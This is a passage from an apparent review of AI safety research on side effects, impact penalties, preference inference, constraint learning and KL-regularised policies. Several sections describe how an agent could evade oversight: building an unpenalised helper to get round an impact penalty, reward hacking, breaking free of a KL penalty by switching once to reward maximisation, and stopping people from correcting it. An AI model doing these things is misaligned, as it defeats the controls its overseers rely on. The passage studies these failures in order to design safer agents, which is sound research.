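The weight adjusts itself while the agent works:

new weight = old weight + η × (harm − target rate)

Harm is 1 if the last action caused a problem and 0 otherwise, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With a target of 5 per cent and η = 0.1, the weight rises by 0.095 after a harmful action and falls by 0.005 after a harmless one. Nineteen harmless actions therefore cancel one harmful action, which matches the target of one in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed the target, even if conditions change or an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires that a high enough weight eventually stops harm. In practice the default action has to be safe, because a high weight always makes the agent choose it.

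The method was tested on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games that record unethical choices, and on a modified set of programming tasks in which weaker overseers had to restrain a stronger agent that did not share their aims. In both tests, the rate of violations came close to the chosen target. In the games, the agent committed far fewer violations while keeping its reward.

This is the best available way to choose a weight, but someone has to check for harm after each action. If nobody notices that the agent has changed an unrelated file, the weight will fall as if the change had done no harm. A target rate also suits small, frequent problems better than the deletion of a company's database, because the weight would rise only after the data was lost.

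*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports a test in which language-model agents do favours for one another, some of which can harm a team that is absent when the agents agree to them. A penalty for harming the absent team reduced the rate of harm from 43.9 to 24.1 per cent in "trap" favours, which are presumably designed to lead agents to cause such harm. The penalty also reduced the share of favours that agents granted from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent, so part of the improvement came from helping less. Automatic reports of errors caused by earlier actions seemed to let agents keep helping, but in safer ways.

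This experiment shows that substantial harm can remain despite a penalty, even when the designers know what to look for. It does not test a general penalty for change, because the researchers had already identified the harm they wanted to penalise.

### Whether impact can be measured without knowing what people value

Researchers disagree about how far an impact penalty can work without some knowledge of what people care about. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of the field, describes the approach as promising, at least in the medium term, but identifies serious problems even in defining low impact.

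#### The case for a neutral measure

The SafeLife paper gives a bound that holds for any objective. Suppose an objective gives a reward of 0 to 1 point per step, with future rewards discounted by a factor of γ = 0.99 per step. The maximum total is then 100 points. If an agent can undo a change in three steps and redo it in three, the change can alter the attainable total by at most (1 − 0.99³)/(1 − 0.99), or about 3 points. An agent that makes only easily reversible changes therefore keeps almost all of its ability to pursue the correct objective, whatever that turns out to be.

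A more general argument starts from the fact that designers often correct an agent after seeing what it does. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) consider an agent that will learn its true objective only later. Until then, it knows which objectives are possible and how likely each is. They compare it to an Uber driver without a passenger, who should wait within easy reach of many likely customers.

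The agent's expected score provably has two parts. The first is the reward it earns before the correction, averaged over the possible objectives. The second is how well it can pursue those objectives from wherever it is when the correction arrives. The best policy maximises the sum, so the agent does useful work while preserving its ability to pursue the possible objectives later.

If the correction has the same probability p of arriving at every step, the agent can treat the problem as ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward:

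reward in a state = (1 − p) × average reward + p × average attainable reward

This also lets designers interpret the weight, which is p/(1 − p) in an equivalent version of the formula that looks much like an impact penalty. Designers should use a weight of about 0.11 if they expect to correct the agent after about 10 steps, and about 0.01 if they expect to correct it after 100. The weight is higher when the correction is expected soon because the agent will need its other abilities sooner.

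Turner and colleagues tested AUP against this standard in the gridworlds with the crate and the pacing person. They let the agent act for 10 steps, then calculated how well it could pursue 1,000 random objectives. In the crate world, it did better than an agent without a penalty on 78 per cent of them. In the pacing-person world, it did better on only 49 per cent, and the researchers were unsure why. In both worlds, it did much better on the objective the designers intended, and it kept nearly all of its ability to pursue the opposite objective.

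The theorem gives a good reason to preserve options, but it doesn't remove the need for values, because the agent must know which objectives are plausible. Suppose the parcel robot can save 2 points now by breaking a vase, and an intact vase will be worth 20 points if the owner's real objective involves one. Ignoring the discount, the robot should take the detour around the vase only if the probability of such an objective is above 10 per cent. The prior that someone gives the robot will depend on whether they think the owner may care about flowers or consider only parcels.

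Turner and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are hard to specify. They think existing penalties work reasonably well for many choices of the probabilities, but they have not proved that AUP solves their problem. They also warn that their formula, which unlike AUP rewards gains in ability, might lead an agent to stop people from correcting it.

#### The case for including values

Lindner and colleagues argue that any satisfactory measure must distinguish good changes from bad ones. They imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant, with a reward for production and a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. One reaction might release 1 tonne of poison and another 3 tonnes of oxygen for the same amount of product. Any penalty weight that keeps the plant running would make the AI choose the poison, and a higher one would make it shut the plant down. The penalty would also discourage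 the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

Mass is a crude measure, and a defender of AUP could reply that poison reduces what an agent can achieve. But a plant controller can go on making chemicals after the river downstream is dead, so the poison may not reduce what it can achieve. Designers could add auxiliary goals that depend on the river, and Lindner and colleagues accept that AUP allows this. The designers would then have to work out what to value, though, and could leave something out again.

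*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) addresses harm to others directly by combining the agent's own reward with an estimate of how well others will do afterwards. A number called the caring coefficient sets how much each person or agent counts.

In one experiment, two agents share a workshop that has only one key. Each must fetch materials, use the key to enter the factory, make a box and leave. An agent loses a point for every action it takes, and the first agent can save a step by leaving with the key. The table shows what happened when the first agent's own reward had a coefficient of 1.

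| Coefficient for the second agent | First agent's behaviour | First agent's score | Second agent's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | returns the key | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

A very small coefficient was enough because returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and spared the second agent a loss of 90. AUP would not necessarily have the same effect, because an agent that leaves with the key can still use it, so its own abilities may hardly change.

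A large coefficient can itself cause harm. In another example, the shortest path to an exit crosses one agent's garden, which costs the gardener 20 points. The acting agent walks through the garden when the coefficient for the gardener is 0 and goes around it when the coefficient is 1. When the coefficient is 10, it spends 50 points on a fence that protects the garden but forces a third agent to take a longer route.

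The researchers leave open how an agent would learn what everyone else wants. Different people's scores may also use different scales, and adding the scores is meaningful only if someone can compare them. In some versions, the agent is penalised for its effects on others only at the end, which can give it a reason never to finish its task. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* is a later attempt to penalise only harmful changes, using values that the agent estimates by imagining the consequences of its actions.

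The evidence supports using a neutral penalty for some kinds of harm. Random goals can protect a crate or a green pattern because damaging these things also restricts what the agent can do. They offer much less protection when the harm falls entirely on someone else. For those harms, the designer needs at least a rough idea of who is affected and what they want.

### Helpers that the penalty does not cover

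AUP measures what the agent itself can do, which leaves a gap if the agent can build a helper that is not bound by the penalty. Stuart Armstrong examined this problem in *Subagents and impact measures* (2020), which *Low impact agency* cites. Applied to the parcel robot, the objection runs roughly as follows:

1. The parcel robot builds a second robot that wants the parcel delivered but has no impact penalty.
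2. An obedient helper would make the parcel robot more capable, and AUP would penalise the gain. So the parcel robot designs a helper that ignores its orders and holds it back just enough to keep its abilities at their previous level.
3. The helper breaks the vase on its way to deliver the parcel. The parcel robot compares its own next action with doing nothing, but the helper breaks the vase in both cases, so the parcel robot pays no penalty.

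The robot may incur a penalty for building the helper, but only during construction. A measure that covers the whole world could do better. In Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline world, nobody turned the AI on, so the helper would not exist. All the damage the helper did would therefore count toward the penalty, as long as the AI could foresee it and the facts chosen to describe the world reflected it.

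The objection is theoretical, and an agent would need considerable skill to carry out the full plan, but a simpler version of the problem can arise without one. For example, a coding agent might schedule a script that deletes old files every night. A penalty that covers only the agent's own tool calls would count saving the script, which is easy to undo, and would miss the deletions.

### Changing what people believe

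An agent can also cause harm without damaging anything. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) use the title phrase for changes in what people know or believe that the agent's objective did not specify. If a robot moves the plates while their owner is out, the owner will look for them in the wrong cupboard. The robot can easily put the plates back, so a measure based on reversibility would count little or no harm.

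Standard reward functions also depend on the state of the surroundings and not on what anyone believes about them. True beliefs can cause harm too. Klassen and colleagues imagine a man who stays away from a shopping centre during a pandemic because he thinks it is closed. If his virtual assistant correctly tells him it is open, he may go and become infected.

A later study adapted the method from *Be Considerate* so that the robot takes into account what a person has seen. It compared three robots in a simulated kitchen where the person could not watch the robot work or see inside closed cupboards. The first robot considered only its own reward, the second considered the person but assumed she could see everything, and the third allowed for what she could not see. The table shows how many extra points she lost because of each robot's behaviour.

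| Situation | Own reward only | Assumes she sees everything | Allows for what she cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| She needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| She needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| She needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | she never finds them | 0 | 0 |
| The robot may knock over a "wet floor" sign | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The robot may leave a cupboard of expired food open | 8 | 8 | 0 |

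In the first three situations, the third robot gave up 4 extra points to put everything back where the person expected it. In the fourth, it gave up 2 more to walk around the sign. The second robot knocked the sign over because it assumed the person could see the wet floor anyway.

These demonstrations were small and took place under favourable conditions. The researchers wrote the person's possible behaviours by hand and gave the robot the information it needed to predict them. They also set the weights so that her points counted about four times as much as the robot's. A real robot would have to learn what people believe, which is harder to observe than physical damage such as a broken vase.

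The robot also avoids creating a false belief only if it expects the belief to make the person lose points. In the last situation, it closes the cupboard so that she will not find the expired food, eat it and fall ill. That protects her this time, but the food is still there and she still doesn't know about it.

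## Inferring unstated preferences from behaviour and surroundings

A robot that is supposed to avoid damaging other people's property needs some idea of what those people would object to, and most of them will never tell it. It can try to infer this from the state of their rooms, the objective its designer wrote, and how people do the same job themselves. When that evidence is not enough, it can plan for the worst case.

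The parcel robot doesn't know whether its owner minds if it breaks the vase. Breaking it avoids a detour that would lose 2 points, but loses the owner 20 points if the owner minds. If the robot starts with a prior of 0.05 that the owner minds, the expected loss from breaking the vase is 0.05 × 20 = 1 point. This is less than the 2 points lost by taking the detour, so the robot breaks the vase.

But the vase has already stood in the corridor for 30 days. Suppose a careless owner would break it with a probability of 0.1 on any given day, and an owner who minds never would. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

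P(owner minds) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9³⁰) ≈ 0.55

The expected loss is now about 11 points, so the robot takes the detour.

| Days the vase has stood | Chance it would last that long with a careless owner | Chance the owner minds | Expected loss | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | direct |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.099 | 1.98 | direct |
| 8 | 0.43 | 0.109 | 2.2 | detour |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 11.1 | detour |

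The choice reverses on the eighth day. The owner is still much more likely to be careless than careful, but the possible loss is ten times the loss from taking the detour.

### What an intact vase reveals

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm. People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves before a robot arrives, so the surroundings contain information about what they want. Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, compare this approach with an impact penalty, which discourages a robot from affecting its surroundings. A robot with such a penalty might buy a cup of coffee instead of making one, because making it would affect the water and the coffee machine. Shah and Krasheninnikov would rather the robot worked out which effects people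 object to.

The algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, imagines a person called Alice who was active in the room before the robot. It works as follows:

1. Describe each state by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases. Alice's reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the weights θ are unknown.
2. For a candidate θ, predict how Alice would have behaved. The model assumes that she nearly always picks an action that is much better than the others, but chooses almost at random between actions of similar value.
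3. Add up the probabilities of all the pasts that end in the state s₀ in which the robot found the room:

   p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(past ending in s₀ | θ)

4. Adjust θ to make this sum as large as possible, allowing for a prior over the weights.

The room as it is will probably score highest under the inferred reward, so a robot following only this reward would tend to do nothing. The researchers therefore added it to the written reward, multiplied by a weight λ. In small gridworlds, they compared the result with two impact penalties, one that penalised any change in the features and another called relative reachability.

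| World | Penalty for changed features | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vase stands on the direct route | spares it | spares it | spares it |
| A toy train runs along a track | breaks the train | spares it | spares it |
| The train needs a new battery, which the written reward omits | fails | fails | replaces the battery |
| Apples hang on trees and the written reward is zero | does nothing | picks none | picks apples |
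| A vase stands far from Alice's likely route | spares it | spares it | breaks it |

The penalty for changed features made the robot break the train so that the train would stay in one place. In the battery world, Alice started with two batteries, and the robot found one left and the train running. It inferred that she wanted the train to run, but also that she disliked batteries, because the evidence fit both explanations almost equally well.

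In the apple example, the robot saw two apples in a basket and began harvesting without any instruction. Shah and colleagues doubt that this is always desirable, because a robot might carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one its owner set. They suggest separating Alice's current task from the things she always wants left alone, and using only the latter.

The distant vase survived because Alice had no reason to go near it. In the parcel example, suppose the vase stands in a storeroom where even a careless owner would break it only once in 1,000 days. After 30 days, the chance that the owner minds has risen only from 0.05 to 0.051, and the robot drives through the vase. In Alice's case, the robot failed this way when it knew where she had started. If she might have started anywhere, some of her possible routes would have passed the vase.

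The method also depends on knowing how the world works. If a careless owner had a 0.02 chance of breaking the corridor vase each day, instead of 0.1, the probability that the owner minds it being broken would reach only 0.09 after 30 days, and the robot should take the direct route. Shah and colleagues gave their robot the correct dynamics and hand-written features. They also tuned λ for every method, presumably against the true reward, which would not be available in a real household.

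An error about how long Alice had been active did less damage. When the robot assumed 100 steps in the battery world, the only possible history was that she had waited until step 98 to insert the battery. No reward function explained this delay well, and the robot's performance fell towards what it would have achieved with the written reward alone.

An algorithm that infers preferences from signs of effort in people's surroundings can miss preferences that took no effort to satisfy. A vase gathers dust whether or not its owner likes dusty vases, so the dust is little evidence of what the owner wants. People also want oxygen in the air, but nobody put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they need it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots but a possible concern for more capable systems.

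### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that an incomplete objective can still help a robot if the robot knows where the designer tested it. The paper compares this to conversation, where someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said so. Similarly, what a designer leaves out of an objective is informative only if she had an occasion to include it.

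Their formula gives the probability that a designer with a certain true reward writes a certain proxy:

P(proxy | true reward, test world) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the proxy produces in the test world, and β measures how good the designer is at her job. Bayes' rule then inverts the formula to give the probability of each true reward.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the parcel robot's designer chose a proxy with no penalty for breaking the vase over one with a 20-point penalty.

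| Where she tested the robot | Chance she omits the penalty if she minds | Chance she omits it if she doesn't | Revised chance that she minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors with no vases | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| A corridor with a vase on the direct route | 0.14 | 0.55 | 0.013 |

If a designer tested a robot among vases and still wrote no penalty for breaking them, she probably doesn't mind if they break. If there were no vases, proxy rewards with and without the penalty would have produced the same behaviour, so its omission is not evidence of her preference. Marklund and colleagues' model of catastrophe excludes this kind of evidence because it assumes that, given what the designer wants, the proxy doesn't depend on the environment.

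After tests in empty corridors, the probability that the designer minds breakage is still 0.05, so a robot that maximises its expected score will break the vase. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combined the inference with worst-case planning. The robot draws a sample of possible true rewards and picks the route with the highest minimum score across the sample. The direct route scores 6 or −14, depending on whether the designer minds, and the detour scores 4 either way, so the robot takes the detour. But this works only if the sample includes a reward that penalises breakage. At a probability of 0.05, a sample of 10 rewards has a 60 per cent chance of not including one, and a sample of 100 has less than a 1 per cent chance.

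The researchers tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The designer wanted the robot to reach a target and keep off the grass, and her test map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The robot then ran on maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava, which she had not thought of. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava but had no reliable score for it. A robot that followed the written reward literally might drive through the lava, but one that used inverse reward design reliably avoided it.

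In another version, two sensors agreed throughout the designer's tests. On the new map, the sensor used in the written reward registered lava as the target, while the other registered it as grass. A reward based on the other sensor would have fitted the designer's tests equally well. The cautious robot went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

Worst-case planning makes a robot avoid good surprises too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The plan can also depend on where zero is set on each feature's scale, which doesn't affect an ordinary planner. If zero is set at the robot's starting position, the robot tends to stay put when it is very uncertain. In their tests, the robot did better when they set zero at the average feature values it would have met on the designer's map. They expect the right choice to vary from case to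 case. They did not study real designers, whose mistakes may follow patterns that the formula ignores.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point to another assumption, that the written reward already produces nearly the right behaviour where the designer tested it. Their method does not need this. It keeps the written reward and learns a correction g from people's choices between pairs of runs:

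repaired reward = written reward + g

One run in each pair usually comes from a robot that optimises the current reward and the other from a reference policy, such as an older system. A standard formula predicts how often a person will prefer run A to run B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

The parcel robot's direct run scores 6 and a reference run that detours round the vase scores 4, so the written reward predicts that people will choose the detour only 12 per cent of the time. If they keep choosing it, the reward needs correcting. Raising the detour's score or lowering the direct run's score would fit the choices equally well, but the method favours lowering, on the assumption that most faulty rewards score bad behaviour too highly. A correction of −4 on the step that breaks the vase raises the prediction to 88 per cent. The method is designed to leave the written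 reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly.

On a set of benchmarks known for reward hacking, the method matched or beat every other method in the comparison, and it needed substantially fewer choices than learning a reward from scratch. But a program made those choices using the same preference formula as the method, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with people who are inconsistent or who overlook an object such as a vase.

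### Learning from what people avoid

A robot can also infer what is off limits by watching someone do the job. If the owner carries parcels by a 6-step route when a 4-step route is available, something on the shorter one is probably forbidden. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses this inference. Given safe demonstrations and a score for each route, its method generates better-scoring routes that the demonstrator could have taken, treats them as unsafe, and searches for a set of forbidden states that the demonstrations avoid and every unsafe route enters.

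One demonstration usually has several possible explanations. If the owner avoids a direct route that crosses a rug before it reaches the vase, she may be protecting either the rug or the vase. If she walks across the rug on another errand, the robot can rule out the rug, as long as the same things are off limits on every errand.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, apply this idea with neural networks. A friend who is making toast or washing up in someone's kitchen will try not to break the plates, although neither request mentions them. The method looks for such a shared constraint c by solving

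max over c and λ, min over π: [score of the expert − score of π]

Here π is the robot's policy, and each score is the task reward minus λ times the violations of c. The program alternates between training the robot to get the highest score it can under the current constraint and changing the constraint to penalise whatever the robot does that the expert does not. With several tasks, one constraint has to work for all of them.

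Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. On single tasks, the method recovered a speed limit and a boundary line almost exactly, but only because the researchers had restricted it to simple rules about speed or position. They then tried a maze with walls that the ant could pass through for a penalty. From one task, the method learned nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning a separate constraint for each task and then combining the ten did not work either. When the method learned one constraint from all ten tasks together, it approximately recovered the real walls.

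The demonstrations came from a program trained with the true constraint, and the learner also knew the reward for each task. An owner carrying parcels may take the long way round to see who is in the kitchen, and a robot that doesn't know this will conclude that the short route is forbidden.

Even perfect demonstrations may not identify the constraint, because two constraints that differ only where the expert never goes fit the demonstrations equally well. Kim and colleagues prove that the constraint is unique if there are as many sufficiently different optimal experts as there are combinations of state and action. The parcel robot's small world has 24 states, so with five actions, meeting this condition would take 120 experts. The researchers consider this too demanding and instead prove the weaker result that, with enough example tasks, the learned constraint works well on average for new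 tasks of the same kind.

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) identifies a further problem with moving a learned constraint to another machine. It shows that these methods learn roughly the set of states from which failure is no longer avoidable, rather than the failure itself, such as hitting the vase. A heavy robot that needs three squares to stop would learn to stay three squares away from the vase. A light robot using the same constraint would stay farther away than necessary, and a heavy robot using the light one's constraint might hit the vase. The paper suggests learning constraints from machines that move differently and forbidding only the states that every constraint forbids.

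A constraint tied to one machine is less of a drawback when the goal is to protect that machine. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) builds on Kim and colleagues' method to learn control barrier functions, which engineers use to keep a system's commands within a safe region.

### Planning for events that have never happened

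People can't demonstrate how to avoid a danger they haven't thought of. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) defines an agent that is cautious about unprecedented events and can hand a decision to a mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe.

The agent keeps a list of possible models of the world, each with a probability. It takes the most probable models until they cover more than a fraction β of the total, then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

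policy = argmax over π of [min over the selected models of V(π)]

V(π) is the expected future reward of policy π in a given model. Suppose the parcel robot has two models. In the first, which has probability 0.95, nothing happens when a vase breaks. In the second, which has probability 0.05, the owner responds by switching the robot off for good, so it earns no more reward. At β = 0.9, the robot needs to consider only the first model, so it drives through the vase. At β = 0.97, it must consider both, so it takes the detour.

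The agent decides whether to defer by picking one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities. It calculates how well the mentor would do in that world, and if the result exceeds the agent's own worst case by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if every policy has a worst case of zero. The agent tends to defer where its plausible models disagree, because disagreement lowers its worst case relative to what the mentor might achieve.

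Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of deferring eventually falls to zero and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. It can do better. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between two actions and one earns more, the agent learns to favour that one. Their main safety result concerns any event that has never happened before:

P(the agent never causes it first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c × w)

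Here w is the prior probability of the true model. The proof uses a second model that matches the real world until the event occurs, after which all reward stops forever. The constant c is the second model's prior probability divided by w. No observation before the event can distinguish the two models, so the evidence never counts against the second one. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the second model, in which causing the event has no value.

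The guarantee can require extreme pessimism. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β = 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which should raise w, the probability of the true model. If w reached 0.5, β could be 0.999995.

Such an agent also avoids harmless events that have never happened before. It won't make the first delivery to a new office until the mentor has made one, because that delivery is as unprecedented as breaking a vase for the first time. The theorem does not rule out accidents that the mentor causes, and once one has happened, the same kind of event is no longer unprecedented. Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an ideal that a computer could run only with very simple sets of models, and they support it with proofs, not experiments.

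Recent work applies a similar pessimism to the reward in a form that a computer can handle. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from a reference policy already in use and assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r over the situations it meets. They train the agent against the worst reward that fits this assumption. Its improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward, is then at least

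r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²)

G is the improvement according to the proxy, and χ² measures how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. If G is 1 and χ² is 2, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees an improvement of at least 0.46. With a correlation of 0.6, the lower bound is −0.2, so the new policy could be worse than the reference.

In five test environments, this approach had better worst-case results than an earlier method that optimises the proxy and penalises departures from the reference policy. It optimises for the worst case, but its average results were also higher and steadier over a wide range of correlations. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the reference policy visits. Outside those situations, the correlation provides no information and the worst possible reward has no lower limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward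 Hacking* (2026) uses a gentler method, weakening the agent's learning wherever the reward is likely to be badly wrong.

### When no hypothesis includes the vase

All these methods choose among possibilities that someone has supplied. If the parcel robot's prior that the owner minds is 0 instead of 0.05, Bayes' rule gives

P(owner minds) = 0 / (0 + 1 × 0.9³⁰) = 0

The answer is still 0 after 90 days, although a careless owner's vase would have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting that long. The calculation treats the vase's survival as luck, however improbable. A designer could add an alarm that goes off when no hypothesis explains the evidence well. But if the robot's model of the world contains no vases, it can't use their survival as evidence, and the alarm won't go off.

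A missing feature limits each method differently. Shah and colleagues' algorithm can only put weights on features in its list. If the list doesn't include broken vases, the algorithm can't give them a weight, even if every vase has stayed intact for thirty years. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' correction can lower the score for breaking a vase only if its inputs change when a vase breaks.

Constraint inference may find a substitute for the intended rule that works for a while. If the program can express only rules about position, it may learn to avoid the square where the vase stands. This protects the vase until someone moves it. The robot will then keep avoiding the empty square and break the vase in its new position.

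Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn of a worse problem with inverse reward design, which would probably fail if the robot described terrain only by its amounts of red, green and blue. Suppose the target is pure yellow (red plus green), the grass is pure green and the lava is pure red. The reward is a weighted sum of the colours, with 1 for the target and −0.2 for grass. The weight on green must then be −0.2 and the weight on red 1.2, so lava scores 1.2, more than the target. Every reward that fits the designer's wishes about the target and the grass sends the robot into the lava, so sampling more of them will not help.

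However, a robot can avoid a danger without having a category for it. In the harder versions of Lavaland, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 numbers describing each square. Many weighted sums of those numbers fitted the designer's scores for dirt, grass and the target, and some happened to give lava a low score. The robot planned for the worst case among these sums, so it avoided the lava. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as the target, which left the robot little information to tell them apart.

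Designers can therefore reduce the risk by keeping detailed observations and a wide range of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter suggest the widest range, every model a computer could in principle simulate, because their guarantee requires the true model of the world to be among the agent's hypotheses. Nobody can run the agent in full with that many hypotheses. A practical system needs a shorter list that still includes models that represent vases, perhaps with help from a language model that has learned from human writing what people tend to mind.

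## Using the common sense of pretrained models

Designers no longer have to think of vases themselves for a robot to consider them. A language model picks up most of its everyday knowledge during *pretraining*, the stage in which it learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing.

People leave common sense out of their instructions, but they often write about it when something goes wrong. Suppose a story includes the text "He dragged the box through the hall and smashed her grandmother's vase. When she came home, she was". A model predicts the next word better if it gives "furious" a higher probability than "delighted", so training pushes it towards representing that people mind broken heirlooms. It can also learn that people mind a crushed paper cup much less, a difference that relative reachability doesn't capture.

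Researchers had earlier tried to enter such knowledge by hand. The Cyc project, which began in 1984, paid people to write everyday facts in formal logic. A hand-written collection covers only what its writers thought to include, and the softbot's constraints had the same weakness.

Human writing also has gaps, because people mostly write about things worth remarking on. For example, hardly anyone has had a reason to write that a car must be at the car wash to be washed there.

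### Asking a model before acting

The simplest way to use this knowledge is to make the language model a judge. Before each move, the parcel robot could describe its planned action to the model, which would estimate the probability that the owner would object. If the estimate for breaking the vase is 0.9, the expected loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18 points, and the robot can subtract that from the score of the direct route. Alternatively, the robot can veto any action whose estimated probability is above some threshold. A veto suits irreversible harm better, because no task reward can outweigh it.

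The judge's answer depends on the description. "Move forward one square" sounds harmless even if a vase stands in that square. A robot that does not recognise vases will leave the vase out of its description, so the judge's common sense will not help.

A developer can also use the judge's scores as a reward during training, so that the robot learns to avoid breakages and doesn't need to consult anyone while it works. But the robot may then learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's guilt-like penalty carries the same risk. The risk is milder when the judge is used to veto plans. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1 harmful plan in 100 and a planner keeps rewording a harmful plan until one version passes. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 versions passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

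A third option is to ask the model once for a list of things an office robot should leave alone. A person can check the list, and a conventional planner can enforce it much as Weld and Etzioni's did. This arrangement is the easiest to inspect, but the list won't cover anything the model omitted until someone updates it.

### A penalty for unusual behaviour

A pretrained model can also act, by producing the words or commands that a person would probably produce next. Developers often use this behaviour as a *default policy*. They train the model further to earn reward on some task, and subtract points when its behaviour departs from the default:

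score = expected reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(x) × ln(π(x) / π₀(x))

Here π₀(x) is the probability that the default policy takes action x, π(x) is the probability that the new policy takes it, and β is the weight of the penalty. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in Marklund and colleagues' minimum. It is 0 when the two policies match and grows when the new policy often does things that the default rarely does. If the new policy always takes an action that the default takes one time in 1,000, the divergence is ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

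The policy with the highest score has a simple form:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) × exp(r(x) / β)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this works like Bayes' rule, with the default policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

Suppose the parcel robot's default policy imitates human couriers and takes the direct route, through the vase, 1 per cent of the time. The direct route scores 6 and the detour scores 4.

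| Weight β | Chance that the robot breaks the vase |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 97% |

This penalty requires only the two policies' probabilities, which a language model calculates anyway. It requires no baseline state or prediction of what will happen to the vase. But it penalises an excellent new route as much as a destructive one if couriers take both equally rarely. The penalty's weight matters as much here as it did for impact penalties.

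If the default policy never takes an action, the new policy won't take it either, whatever the reward. Other ways of comparing policies lack this property. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) consider total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A limit of 0.1 on this distance would let the robot break the vase in one run out of ten even if no courier ever had. Cohen and colleagues prove that under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, which are the most worrying ones if the reward is wrong.

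### When the default policy is only an imitation

The protection is weaker when the default policy imitates trusted people and has to guess what they would do. Every pretrained model is in this position. Cohen and colleagues argue that a capable agent could then break free of the penalty, for the following reasons:

1. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator cannot rule out actions that the people would never take. It has not seen enough to be sure, so it gives those actions some probability.
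2. It should be especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour, because a simple explanation of what people do is more likely to be right than a complicated one.
3. Maximising the reward is often simple to describe, even when it is hard to do.
4. The agent can therefore pay a single penalty to switch to maximising reward. After the switch, the imitator expects more of the same, so carrying on costs almost nothing.

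Training makes the imitator give reasonable probabilities to the things people do, but it does not ensure a probability of zero for things they never do. If couriers never break vases but the imitator breaks a vase in 1 of every 1,000 runs, a robot that copies the imitator has a divergence of 0 from its default policy (the imitator) and an infinite divergence from the couriers.

The proof uses an idealised imitator that considers every program that could have produced the couriers' behaviour and favours short programs. Say the robot is about to make its first delivery to a hospital. For every program that describes the couriers, there is a slightly longer one that means "behave like the couriers until the first hospital delivery, then maximise points". Both fit all past deliveries perfectly, so the data can't separate them. The longer program is less probable only because of its length, and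 each extra bit halves its prior. If the addition took 20 bits, the total penalty for switching to it would be at most about 14 nats, however long the robot worked afterwards.

More training data helps very little. It removes some of the simple "firsts" that could trigger the switch, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the remaining ones grow more complex extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter road conditions missing from their enormous datasets.

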